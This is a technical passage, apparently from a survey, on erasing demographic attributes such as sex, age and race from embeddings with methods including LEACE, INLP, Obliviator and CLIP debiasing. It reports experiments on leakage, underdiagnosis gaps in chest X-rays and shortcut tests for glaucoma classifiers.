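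INLP does worse here. A linear classifier separates the groups perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second, so the first round removes that direction. The women's average is still higher than the men's afterward, and a cutoff at 1 classifies three of the four people correctly. A second round would remove the only direction left and reduce every embedding to (0, 0). INLP also removes more than necessary from real embeddings. LEACE erased 18 parts of speech from a language model by removing 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by guessing.

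A new linear classifier trained without regularisation on the erased embeddings makes the same predictions after mean projection as after LEACE, because both remove exactly the direction d. LEACE changes the embeddings less, which matters mainly for existing classifiers and for nonlinear ones.

*LEACE* also tests how erasure affects decisions. BERT, a language model, embeds short biographies, and a classifier predicts each person's profession from the embeddings. With the original classifier, erasure lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and the typical difference between men's and women's true-positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier on the erased embeddings raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the difference to 0.158. Anyone who receives erased embeddings will train their own classifier on them, so the refitted result is probably the better guide.

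### Same average, different spread

Equal averages are a weak condition. Suppose the embedding is a single number x that follows a normal distribution with mean zero in both groups, with a variance of 1 for men and 4 for women. Mean projection and LEACE leave it unchanged, since there is no difference in averages to remove, and logistic regression learns nothing from it. But women's values tend to lie further from zero. The two densities are equal where

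$$e^{-x^2/2}=\tfrac12e^{-x^2/8},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |x|=\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{3}\ln 2}=1.36$$

A probe that predicts "woman" when |x| exceeds 1.36 correctly identifies 50% of women and 83% of men, for a balanced accuracy of 66%. If the embedding has ten independent numbers like this, a threshold on the sum of their squares gives a balanced accuracy of 93%. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, so small differences in spread can add up to almost complete leakage.

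The example also shows a limit of the guarantee against linear predictors. When women and men have the same average embedding, any linear score has the same average for both groups, but a threshold on that score can still select them at different rates. Selecting everyone with x above 1.36 applies a linear threshold to the embedding, and it selects 25% of women and 9% of men.

Experiments agree with the calculation. After INLP had reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the word embeddings to 49.3%, a small neural network still reached 85.0%. He et al. applied LEACE to embeddings of CelebA faces from two contrastive image-text encoders (CLIP and SigLIP), DINOv2 and a masked autoencoder. They averaged the results over 85 pairs of facial attributes, using one attribute in each pair as the task and erasing the other. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe scored an AUC of exactly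 0.5, as the theory requires. On new people, linear probes reached AUCs of 0.538 to 0.554 and neural networks reached 0.863 to 0.903.

A small amount of linear information about the attribute remains in new people's embeddings because the engineer has to estimate the averages from a sample. The squared error of these estimates is roughly proportional to the number of dimensions divided by the number of people in the sample. An eraser fitted to 768-dimensional embeddings from a few hundred people will therefore leave a good deal of this information in place.

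### LEACE on chest X-rays

Askari and Golnari used LEACE to test whether removing demographic information makes diagnoses fairer and whether it hides which patients' scans were in the training data. People often assume that one remedy will do both. The main data were 44,622 X-rays of 15,000 patients from CheXpert, a public collection. The three frozen encoders were BiomedCLIP, a contrastive image-text model; DINOv2; and RAD-DINO, a self-supervised encoder trained on X-rays.

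For each seed, Askari and Golnari split the patients into 10,500 for training and attacks, 1,500 for setting thresholds and 3,000 for testing. They trained 200 small classifiers to recognise 14 findings, each on a random half of the 10,500, so that every patient was in the training data of exactly 100 classifiers. The membership attack compares a patient's scores from those 100 with the scores from the other 100. To measure fairness, they trained one further classifier on all 10,500 patients and recorded underdiagnosis, the rate at which it labelled diseased patients as having no finding.

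They erased sex, race and age together with LEACE, trained new probes, and obtained these AUCs:

| Encoder | Embedding | Sex: linear | Sex: neural | Age: linear | Age: neural | Race: linear | Race: neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Original | 0.893 | 0.914 | 0.746 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.683 |
| BiomedCLIP | After LEACE | 0.564 | 0.794 | 0.442 | 0.561 | 0.512 | 0.591 |
| RAD-DINO | Original | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.872 | 0.853 | 0.802 | 0.804 |
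| RAD-DINO | After LEACE | 0.683 | 0.994 | 0.511 | 0.692 | 0.541 | 0.666 |

On RAD-DINO, the neural network predicted sex almost as well after erasure as before. On BiomedCLIP, its score fell more, to 0.794, which is still substantial leakage. Even the linear probes recovered some sex information, possibly because Askari and Golnari fitted LEACE on individual X-rays but ran the probes on each patient's average embedding.

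The effect on diagnosis was larger. The next table shows the underdiagnosis gap between each age group and patients aged 60 to 80, the gap between Black and White patients, and the AUC of the membership attack, all for classifiers with one hidden layer:

| Measure | BiomedCLIP before | BiomedCLIP after | RAD-DINO before | RAD-DINO after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
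| Gap, 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Gap, 80 and over | −0.027 | +0.035 | – | – |
| Gap, Black and White | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Membership attack | 0.698 | 0.700 | 0.907 | 0.913 |

A gap of 0.167 means that a classifier that misses disease in 20% of ill patients aged 60 to 80 misses it in almost 37% of those under 40. On BiomedCLIP, LEACE removed two thirds of this gap, and the average AUC for the findings fell by about 0.02. On RAD-DINO, it removed a quarter, and the AUC fell by about 0.01. The oldest patients did not gain on BiomedCLIP, where their underdiagnosis went from slightly below the reference group's to slightly above it.

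Erasure did not change how well membership inference attacks identified patients in the training data. Patients whose embeddings revealed more about their sex, race or age were also no easier to identify, and all 72 correlations on CheXpert were at most 0.035 in absolute value. Vulnerable patients tended to have unusual combinations of findings, and the way the classifier was trained mattered much more than their demographics. On RAD-DINO, the attack's AUC was 0.907 against a neural network trained for 30 passes through the data and 0.694 against a linear classifier, which diagnosed about as well as the network. Stopping the network after five passes also lowered the AUC to 0.694. A hospital worried about membership inference should therefore change how it trains the classifier, since erasing demographics won't help.

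Askari and Golnari attach several caveats. They fitted LEACE on all 15,000 patients, including the test set, to study the effect of erasure, not to test a product. This probably explains the linear AUC of 0.442 for age, which is worse than guessing. When the group averages match over all patients, any difference among those used to train the probe implies an opposite difference among the rest. Linear probes would probably recover more on new patients. The confidence intervals for the changes in the gaps are based on three seeds, and the one for the Black-White gap on BiomedCLIP includes zero. RAD-DINO's pretraining data include CheXpert. The gaps followed a different pattern on a second X-ray collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, so the fairness result may not hold at other hospitals. Removing an unrelated direction might also have changed the gaps, and a matched erasure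 test can check this.

### When the attribute and the diagnosis overlap

Erasure can damage the task if the attribute is associated with it. In He and colleagues' example, the task is to detect pneumothorax and the sensitive attribute is the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the X-rays with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. A perfect linear score, equal to 1 for pneumothorax and 0 otherwise, would therefore average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. LEACE forces these averages to be equal. If it does so by lowering every score in the tube group by 0.77, a patient with both pneumothorax and a tube scores 0.23, close to the 0 of a patient with neither, and treated cases become hard to detect.

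He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. When task and attribute are associated, an embedding with a useful linear signal for the task can't have equal group averages both overall and within each diagnosis. Their alternative, TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE), equalises the averages only within each diagnosis and leaves the association that the diagnosis itself implies. Fitting it requires diagnosis and attribute labels, but applying it to new patients requires neither. With two diagnoses and two groups, it removes at most two directions.

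These are the AUCs on RAD-DINO embeddings, with the last row measured among patients with the same diagnosis:

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, best attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

TC-LEACE recovered three quarters of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost under LEACE, with no detectable increase in leakage beyond the diagnosis. But an AUC of 0.767 is poor protection in either case. The estimates are also uncertain for images that show a tube without pneumothorax, since the whole collection has only 170 of them. On CelebA, TC-LEACE had a clear advantage only for strongly associated pairs of attributes. For weakly associated pairs it did slightly more damage than LEACE, perhaps because it removes a second direction.

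A third method made leakage worse. It predicts each embedding from the person's attribute and subtracts the prediction, so the custodian needs everyone's attribute before release. For patients with a tube, the prediction includes the typical signs of pneumothorax. If such a patient has no pneumothorax, the method subtracts signs that were never in the image, which leaves an embedding unusual enough to reveal the tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the method raised a neural network's AUC for detecting tubes by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original embeddings.

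### Nonlinear erasure

Kernel methods were an early attempt to stop nonlinear probes. They compute many nonlinear features of the embedding, such as squares and products, and apply a linear eraser to them. In the example with variances of 1 and 4, erasing the difference in the average of x² would give both groups the same variance.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this protects only against linear classifiers on the chosen features. Suppose x is 1 or −1 with equal probability for men. For women, it is 0 three quarters of the time and otherwise 2 or −2 with equal probability. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so logistic regression on x and x² learns nothing about gender, even though checking whether |x| equals 1 identifies everyone's gender.

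Iterative gradient-based projection, introduced in *Shielded Representations* (2023), replaces INLP's linear classifier with a neural one. Let f(h) be the logarithm of the odds that the probe gives to "woman". Each round trains a new probe and moves every embedding towards the point where the odds are even:

$$h\leftarrow h-f(h)\,\frac{\nabla f(h)}{\lVert\nabla f(h)\rVert^2}$$

In the variance example, the best probe gives log-odds of f(x) = 0.375x² − 0.69. At x = 3, the log-odds are 2.68 and the gradient is 2.25, so the first round moves a person there to 3 − 2.68/2.25 = 1.81, closer to the boundary at 1.36. As with adversarial training, a different probe may still recover the attribute afterwards.

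Newer methods try to make the groups' whole distributions alike. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projection that matches the groups' densities, and describes the general problem as largely open. Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, lowers HSIC, the kernel measure of dependence that some training penalties use. In each round, a small network transforms the embeddings to reduce their dependence on the attribute while keeping them dependent on the original embeddings and, if available, the task labels. A second step then selects the nonlinear features that carry the most of this useful information and have no covariance with the attribute, and the next round starts from those features.

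Akbari and colleagues tested Obliviator on frozen BERT embeddings, erasing gender from biographies and race from two sets of tweets. Without task labels, it reduced the accuracy of the best of several nonlinear probes to about that of always guessing the larger group. With the best earlier method, accuracy remained 8 to 12 points higher. Task performance fell substantially under Obliviator, though the loss varied with the language model that produced the embeddings. The loss was also larger when the sample used for erasure was skewed, for instance when 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones came from one group.

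Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, found a cheaper way to remove about as much. They train an autoencoder in which the encoder e compresses h into a new vector z = e(h), and the decoder D has to rebuild h from z and the attribute:

$$L=\lVert h-D(e(h),A)\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(z,A)$$

Since the decoder gets the attribute for free, z doesn't need to carry it. The method uses attribute labels but no task labels. The next table shows how accurately classifiers predicted profession from the erased biographies, at similar levels of leakage. The ranges for Obliviator cover its versions with and without profession labels:

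| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession: Obliviator | Profession: autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

Guessing achieves about 56%, so both methods left some information about gender on LLaMA. None of these models is a contrastive image or speech encoder, and the results may differ for those encoders.

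Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder rebuilds h perfectly and z is independent of the attribute, z retains as much information about h as any independent representation could. Training only approximates both conditions. The proof also assumes that the embedding consists of the attribute and other content independent of it. That content may not be what a later task needs. Suppose an embedding records only gender and hair length, and 90% of men and 90% of women have the hair length typical for their gender. The vector z could record whether a person's hair length is typical for their gender. This is independent of gender, and the decoder can recover hair length from z and gender together. But z alone gives no information about whether the hair is long or short. Someone who knows the person's hair length from another source could also combine it with z to determine their gender with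 certainty.

Existing classifiers also can't use z, because it is a new kind of vector. The engineer could decode everyone's z with the same value of the attribute, for example "woman". The result has the format of the original embeddings, and because it depends only on z, it reveals no more about gender than z does. Obliviator's output can also have a different number of dimensions from its input, according to *MANCE* (2026). *MANCE* adds a step to these erasers that keeps their edits close to the region where natural embeddings lie, which reduces the damage to other information.

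*LEACE* conjectures that nobody can efficiently protect an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the attribute in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to find it without the key.

### Correcting image-text encoders

Erasing an attribute from CLIP and similar models is more complicated because people use their image and text embeddings together. An image search ranks photographs by their similarity to the embedding of a query such as "a photo of a smart person". A zero-shot classifier, which needs no training examples, compares a photograph with the embedding of each class name. Gender associations can be present in either the text or the image embeddings. For example, the text embedding for "doctor" may be closer to the one for "man" than to the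 one for "woman", and photographs of men may be closer to "doctor" than photographs of women are.

The usual measure for search is MaxSkew@k. For each group, it takes the logarithm of the group's share of the top k results divided by its target share, and reports the largest value. If men and women should each make up half of the results, a MaxSkew of 0.233 means one gender fills 63% of them. In *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*, Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) measured this value for one version of CLIP, averaged over neutral queries about character on the FairFace photographs, with k set to 1,000. Three other versions scored between 0.185 and 0.202.

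Berg and colleagues correct the query by placing two learned vectors in front of its words, leaving both encoders frozen. An adversary tries to predict the gender of the person in each photograph from its similarity to the neutral queries, and training adjusts the vectors to make the adversary fail. The vectors could do this by making every similarity meaningless, so training also includes CLIP's usual contrastive loss on captioned photographs. With the adversary alone, the bias measures fell by 69% to 80%, but performance on ordinary image tasks fell by up to 25%. With both losses, bias fell by 52% to 65% and performance changed by −1% to +3%. A reduction of that size would lower a MaxSkew of 0.233 to about 0.1, meaning one gender would fill roughly 55% of the results.

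Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, need no photographs or labels at all. They embed phrases such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", put these embeddings in the columns of a matrix B, and remove them from every text embedding with the projection

$$P_0=I-B(B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}$$

This is crude, since it also removes whatever the two phrases have in common, such as the fact that they describe people. The direction from "male" to "female" may also differ from the one between "male doctor" and "female doctor". Chuang and colleagues therefore calibrate the projection with n pairs of phrases that differ only in gender. If δ_k is the difference between the two embeddings in pair k, the calibrated projection is

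$$P^*=P_0\,(I+\lambda C)^{-1},\qquad C=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\delta_k\delta_k^{\top}$$

The second factor shrinks embeddings along the directions in which the pairs differ. If λ = 100 and there is a single pair whose embeddings are 0.5 apart, it divides the component along their difference by 1 + 100 × 0.5² = 26.

They tested zero-shot classification of blond and dark hair on CelebA. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest among the four combinations of hair colour and gender:

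| CLIP image encoder | Correction | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | 75.9% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Calibrated projection | 82.2% | 84.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | None | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | Plain projection | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | Calibrated projection | 76.1% | 86.2% |

Calibration improved results for the worst-served group with both encoders, whereas plain projection made them slightly worse with the larger one. Some methods that train on labelled photographs did better than calibration, and the best of them reached 84.6% for the worst-served group on ViT-L/14.

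Projection that removes gender from all text can also make a search or an image generator ignore the word "female" in "a female doctor". *SANER* (2024) tries to avoid this. It first replaces gendered words in a caption with neutral ones, such as "woman" with "person", then trains a small extra layer on the text encoder so that the neutral caption doesn't lean towards any group. Two further losses keep the new text embeddings close to the old ones and aligned with the images. The method needs no labels for the people in the photographs because it learns what to correct from words.

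All three methods change only the text side. They can make search results more balanced, but a probe can still predict gender from the image embeddings as well as before. A company that releases image embeddings therefore has to change the embeddings themselves. DeAR, a 2023 method by Seth and colleagues, learns a correction to add to each image embedding to offset the bias. An engineer can also apply any of the erasers above to the image embeddings.

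Removing the attribute from only the image embeddings or only the text embeddings can weaken the match between them. Suppose a photograph of a woman reading and its caption both have the embedding (0.8, 0.6), where the second number represents gender, so their cosine similarity is 1. If the engineer sets the second number to zero in the image embedding only, the similarity falls to 0.8. Setting it to zero in both restores the similarity to 1, but the caption "a man reading" then matches the photograph equally well. Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024) attribute much of the performance lost by earlier methods to this kind of imbalance between image and text, and correct both together in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*.

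Which parts of the embedding to remove, and how much to correct the image and text sides, are also unsettled. One older method deletes the individual coordinates that carry the most information about gender. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) argues that this information is spread across many coordinates, so the correction should remove a set of directions instead. In *Freeze and Reveal* (2025), correcting CLIP's image encoder eliminated the gender gap on one measure, while correcting the text encoder left a gap of 0.05. For PaliGemma2, Google's image-text model, the gap came mainly from the text side.

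*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) reports a different result for image search with CLIP. Its method, DebiasLens, lowered MaxSkew without attribute labels, and correcting the text alone worked best for queries about character and stereotypes. Correcting both encoders independently gave a skew between those from correcting either one alone, so adding the weaker correction to the better one made the search results less balanced.

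## How to check that the removal worked and made decisions fairer

After removing an attribute, an engineer has to check that other people can't easily recover it and that decisions based on the embeddings have become fairer. The removal method's own scores don't show either. An adversary can fail to predict the attribute during training while a new probe succeeds, and LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors.

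### Six checks before release

The engineer first sets a limit for each check and reserves a test set of people whose data was not used to fit the removal or choose its settings. The engineer then runs each check on both the original and the altered embeddings to show what the removal changed.

1. Train new probes on the frozen embeddings, including one at least as flexible as any model that recipients will build. The typical failure is a linear probe at chance and a neural network well above it. In one test by Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, linear probes could no longer tell from erased embeddings of eye photographs whether a patient was 60 or older. A neural network did so with an AUC of 0.72, the same as before erasure. After Kim and colleagues had removed all linear information about sex and race from chest X-ray embeddings, a neural network still predicted them with AUCs of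 0.97 and 0.91.

2. Measure task accuracy separately for each group. Failure here often looks like success, because the gap closes when the better-served group gets worse. If a classifier's error rates go from 10% for men and 16% for women to 17% for both, the gap is zero and everyone is worse off.

3. Measure error gaps on several tasks. A removal method fails this check if it narrows the gap on the task used during development and widens it on another. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, retested existing methods on two tables of personal data, with four new tasks for each. On some tasks, supposedly fair embeddings led to less fair decisions than the raw data did. They recommend including at least one task that is almost unrelated to the development task. Without any removal, each task should have a demographic parity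 gap between 0.05 and 0.5, so that there is some unfairness to correct.

4. Check combined groups, such as older women. Suppose a classifier misses 10% of ill younger women and ill older men, but 30% of ill younger men and ill older women. If the four groups are the same size, it misses 20% of men, women, younger people and older people, so neither sex nor age shows a gap. Yang and colleagues, who compared an X-ray model with radiologists, found that the model systematically underdiagnosed Black women, among other groups. Small numbers are the main difficulty. With 50 ill older women, a miss rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

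5. Repeat the checks on data from another source. The failure to look for is a gap that was absent at home. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, describe a network that wrongly declared ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate on X-rays from its own hospital. At another hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points.

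6. Repeat the checks after any fine-tuning. An eraser fitted to the original embeddings may no longer work on the new ones. The new labels can also reward a classifier for using the attribute. Overall accuracy may stay the same or even rise when this happens.

Software packages can run many detection methods at once, but those methods need to be tested on data with no leakage. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on synthetic embeddings that contained no information about the group. Three of them gave a false positive every time. Requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree eliminated the false positives.

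### Does less leakage bring fairer decisions?

Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared eight ways of training a text classifier. One task was to tell happy tweets from sad ones, with the author's ethnicity, inferred from dialect, as the sensitive attribute. The other was to identify a person's profession from a biography, with gender as the attribute. Leakage is the accuracy of a new neural network trained to predict the attribute. The gap is the typical difference between the two groups' true-positive rates, in percentage points:

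| Training method | Tweets: leakage | Tweets: gap | Biographies: leakage | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.9% | 38.8 | 98.0% | 14.9 |
| INLP | 86.7% | 14.4 | 97.6% | 11.4 |
| Three adversaries | 78.8% | 9.6 | 88.6% | 9.4 |
| Resampling (FairBatch) | 88.4% | 9.4 | 98.0% | 10.5 |
| Reweighting (EO-GLB) | 85.7% | 9.9 | 97.2% | 11.6 |
| Attribute as an extra input | 100% | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 |
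| Contrastive penalty | 54.2% | 11.9 | 76.3% | 15.7 |
| Contrastive penalty within each class | 80.1% | 15.9 | 84.9% | 14.8 |

The classifier that received the attribute as an input leaked it completely, but its gap on tweets was only a quarter of the original. The contrastive penalty, which discourages the encoder from grouping people by the attribute, reduced leakage the most on both tasks, but on biographies it left a slightly larger gap than no correction did. Shen and colleagues found that low leakage and a small gap had a correlation of 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies.

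Those correlations come from only eight methods, some of which were never meant to reduce leakage, so they don't show that removal is useless. Adversaries reduced both leakage and the gap on both tasks. But a low leakage score can't replace a direct measurement of the gap.

The tweets also show that removal can improve accuracy when the training data are skewed but the test data are balanced. In the training data, 80% of the happy tweets but only 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. Adversaries raised test accuracy from 72.3% to 75.6%. On the biographies, whose training and test data came from the same collection, accuracy fell slightly, from 82.3% to 81.9%.

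*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) proves a result that fits this pattern. The paper calls removal effective if it takes out information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the embedding still contains everything in the input that helps with the task. In the paper's model, ordinary training keeps features related to the attribute only if they help to predict the label. Effective removal therefore discards something useful, so it can't be harmless on test data with the same distribution as the training data. Removal can be both effective and harmless only if the association between attribute and label changes between training and test data.

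This proof assumes an encoder trained on the task's labels. A contrastive encoder can keep gender whether or not a later task needs it. If the task doesn't need gender, removal can be both effective and harmless, even on data like the training data.

### Two X-ray studies that seem to disagree

Yang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on labelled chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, varying the diagnosis, the patient attribute, the training method and its settings. When a network's features contained more information about an attribute, its rate of missed illness tended to differ more between groups. The correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.82 for the five combinations of diagnosis and attribute that they highlight.

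The researchers then tested the networks on X-rays from other hospitals. In five of 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. Choosing the network that leaked least in Boston led to smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. Among the training methods, an adversary with gradient reversal did best. The published p-values, some below 10⁻⁹⁰, appear to compare bootstrap resamples. Drawing more resamples can make such values arbitrarily small, so they are a poor measure of the size of the benefit.

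Kim and colleagues used frozen encoders and X-rays from the same Boston hospital and found no such benefit. They removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together, the three characteristics that mattered most for classification. The average AUC fell by 0.026, but the AUC gaps between the sexes and between age groups didn't shrink, even though the experiment was large enough to detect an average reduction of about 0.002. Removing race alone narrowed the gap between racial groups only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing the two heart conditions widened it to 0.079.

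The studies disagree partly because they used different encoders. Yang and colleagues trained their networks on diagnoses, so the networks may have encoded age because it helped them predict disease. In that case, leakage is a sign of reliance. Leakage from a frozen general-purpose encoder is weaker evidence of reliance. Two of the six encoders in Kim and colleagues' removal experiments, CLIP and BiomedCLIP, are contrastive. Kim and colleagues also removed only linear information, whereas an adversary can remove some nonlinear information too.

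The two studies also measured different gaps. Suppose two ill young patients have scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and two healthy ones have 0.2 and 0.3. If a classifier subtracts 0.2 from each score because the patients are young, the ill ones still rank above the healthy ones, and the AUC among young patients stays at 1. But with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now misses one of the two ill patients. Removing age could correct this error without changing any group's AUC. Yang and colleagues measured missed illness, as did Askari and Golnari, who found smaller gaps after LEACE. Kim and colleagues measured how removal changed AUC gaps, so their result doesn't rule out that removal reduced missed illness.

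The racial gap in Kim and colleagues' study is also partly noise. They measured it for each encoder and finding by subtracting the lowest of four groups' AUCs from the highest, which exaggerates differences when some groups are small. The groups' AUCs, averaged over encoders and findings, were all between 0.752 and 0.767.

### Why equal embeddings can still be unfair

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) argue in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that removing demographic information from embeddings is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness in medicine. They consider it unnecessary because a classifier can ignore that information.

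Forcing two groups' embeddings to have the same distribution can require treating similar patients differently. Suppose ill women in a dataset have more advanced disease than ill men. To match the distributions, the encoder has to give a severe case in a woman the same embedding as a milder case in a man, so a classifier assigns both patients the same risk.

Matching embeddings among patients with the same diagnosis also conflicts with calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in every group. Suppose 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones get a high score, whatever their group. If 30% of older patients and 5% of younger patients are ill, a high score means a 77% chance of disease for an older patient but 30% for a younger one. Yang and colleagues saw this conflict among their networks for recognising X-rays with no finding. Networks with smaller gaps in missed illness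 between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration, with a correlation of −0.85.

Petersen and colleagues add that whether an encoder's embeddings are independent of an attribute depends on the dataset. Even if sex can't be detected in an encoder's embeddings of one hospital's images, it may be detectable in those of another's, so a hospital that receives altered embeddings should run its own probes. They also see a case for milder removal that keeps embeddings from revealing the group more than necessary.

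### The matched erasure test

If removing age makes a glaucoma classifier worse, there are two possible explanations. Glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, becomes more common with age, so the classifier may have been treating older-looking eyes as diseased, which Sharma calls a shortcut. But ageing and glaucoma also change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, in similar ways. Removing age may therefore remove some signs of glaucoma, which Sharma calls an overlap.

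The two explanations make different predictions for a dataset in which age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis. A shortcut becomes useless there, so removing it should cost nothing. With an overlap, removal should still reduce accuracy. The test has five steps:

1. Subtract the average difference between the sexes, and between people above and below 60, from the embeddings by projection. Retrain a linear disease classifier and record the change in AUC.
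2. Pair each diseased patient with a healthy one of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years.
3. Repeat the erasure and retraining on the matched patients alone. Call the change in AUC Δ_M.
4. Randomly reassign the patients' ages and sexes, erase the resulting directions, and record the change again. Do this 20 times.
5. Subtract the average change in step 4 from Δ_M. Repeat the matching 20 times and average the results.

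Step 4 is the shuffled control. Removing any two directions from an embedding can lower accuracy a little, even if they have nothing to do with age or sex. The excess cost is

$$E=\Delta_M-\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\Delta_M^{(k)}$$

where Δ_M^(k) is the change in AUC with the k-th shuffle. In one test on matched patients, removing the real directions changed the AUC by −0.0096 and removing shuffled ones changed it by −0.0016. The excess is −0.0080. A clearly negative excess after matching on both age and sex suggests an overlap.

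Sharma applied the test to glaucoma in two collections of eye photographs, ODIR-5K and PAPILA, and to an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays. With three encoders for each, that makes 12 settings:

| Data and disease | Encoder | Change in AUC, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIR-5K, glaucoma | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.0080 | −0.0003 |
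| ODIR-5K, glaucoma | DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.0010 | −0.0009 |
| ODIR-5K, glaucoma | Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.0030 | +0.0005 |
| PAPILA, glaucoma | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | – |
| PAPILA, glaucoma | DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 | – |
| PAPILA, glaucoma | Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 | – |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | RAD-DINO | −0.016 | −0.0017 | +0.0005 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | DINOv2, base | −0.026 | −0.0059 | 0.0000 |
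| X-rays, enlarged heart | DINOv2, large | −0.023 | −0.0080 | −0.0002 |
| X-rays, effusion | RAD-DINO | −0.013 | +0.0003 | +0.0004 |
| X-rays, effusion | DINOv2, base | −0.022 | −0.0004 | −0.0004 |
| X-rays, effusion | DINOv2, large | −0.016 | 0.0000 | +0.0003 |

Erasure lowered the AUC in all 12 settings, by up to 0.09. In four of them, matching on age alone left a consistent excess drop in AUC, which looked like overlap until Sharma also matched on sex. After the fullest matching available, no excess drop was larger than 0.005, the smallest that Sharma thinks the test can detect. Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 results.

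Only one of these encoders, Dual-IFM, is contrastive. Mensah, Roa and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Foundation Models for Retinal Fundus Images*, trained it with a variant of SimCLR that ends by compressing each image to two numbers for plotting. Dual-IFM accounts for two of the 12 settings, which is little evidence about contrastive encoders in general.

The test also detects overlap poorly. Sharma created an artificial overlap in RETFound's ODIR-5K embeddings by shifting those of diseased eyes along the age direction. The cost of erasure among all patients rose from 0.022 to 0.125, but the excess cost after matching reached only 0.007, because the classifier could recover much of the lost signal from other directions. The test can also report an overlap that doesn't exist. It did so in three of six trials on DINOv2 with artificial labels that contained only an age shortcut,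 giving false excess costs of up to 0.005, which is where the resolution figure comes from.

The evidence from PAPILA is weaker still. Sharma matched its patients on age only, because 79 pairs were too few to match on sex as well. The resolution of 0.005 comes from larger datasets, and with so few pairs the test may well miss effects larger than that.

Even when age is a shortcut, a classifier may be right to use it, because age can also be a legitimate risk factor. Cataract is strongly associated with age in ODIR-5K, and erasing age lowered the AUC for cataract by 0.010 to 0.012. This drop disappeared when patients were matched by age. Under the test's rule, that looks like a shortcut, but Sharma presents cataract as an age-related disease without a shortcut, because the classifiers still reached an AUC of about 0.96 on matched patients. The case against using age is stronger in PAPILA,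 because the healthy volunteers were younger than the patients, which exaggerates how well age predicts glaucoma.

Again, how much a sensitive attribute leaked into the embeddings was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it. On PAPILA, a linear model explained 65% of the variation in age using RETFound's embeddings and 34% using DINOv2's, but erasing age and sex reduced DINOv2's performance more.

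### What fine-tuning can change

Sharma also fine-tuned the last four of RETFound's 24 layers to detect glaucoma, three times on each collection of eye photographs. The third column below shows the rank correlation between age and the glaucoma score among eyes without glaucoma. The last shows how much lower the AUC is when the diseased and healthy eyes come from people of similar age:

| Data and encoder | AUC | Score–age correlation | AUC lost after age matching |
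|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILA, frozen | 0.826 | 0.26 | 0.042 |
| PAPILA, fine-tuned | 0.827–0.837 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.097–0.111 |
| ODIR-5K, frozen | 0.827 | 0.11 | 0.012 |
| ODIR-5K, fine-tuned | 0.910–0.912 | 0.15 | 0.011 |

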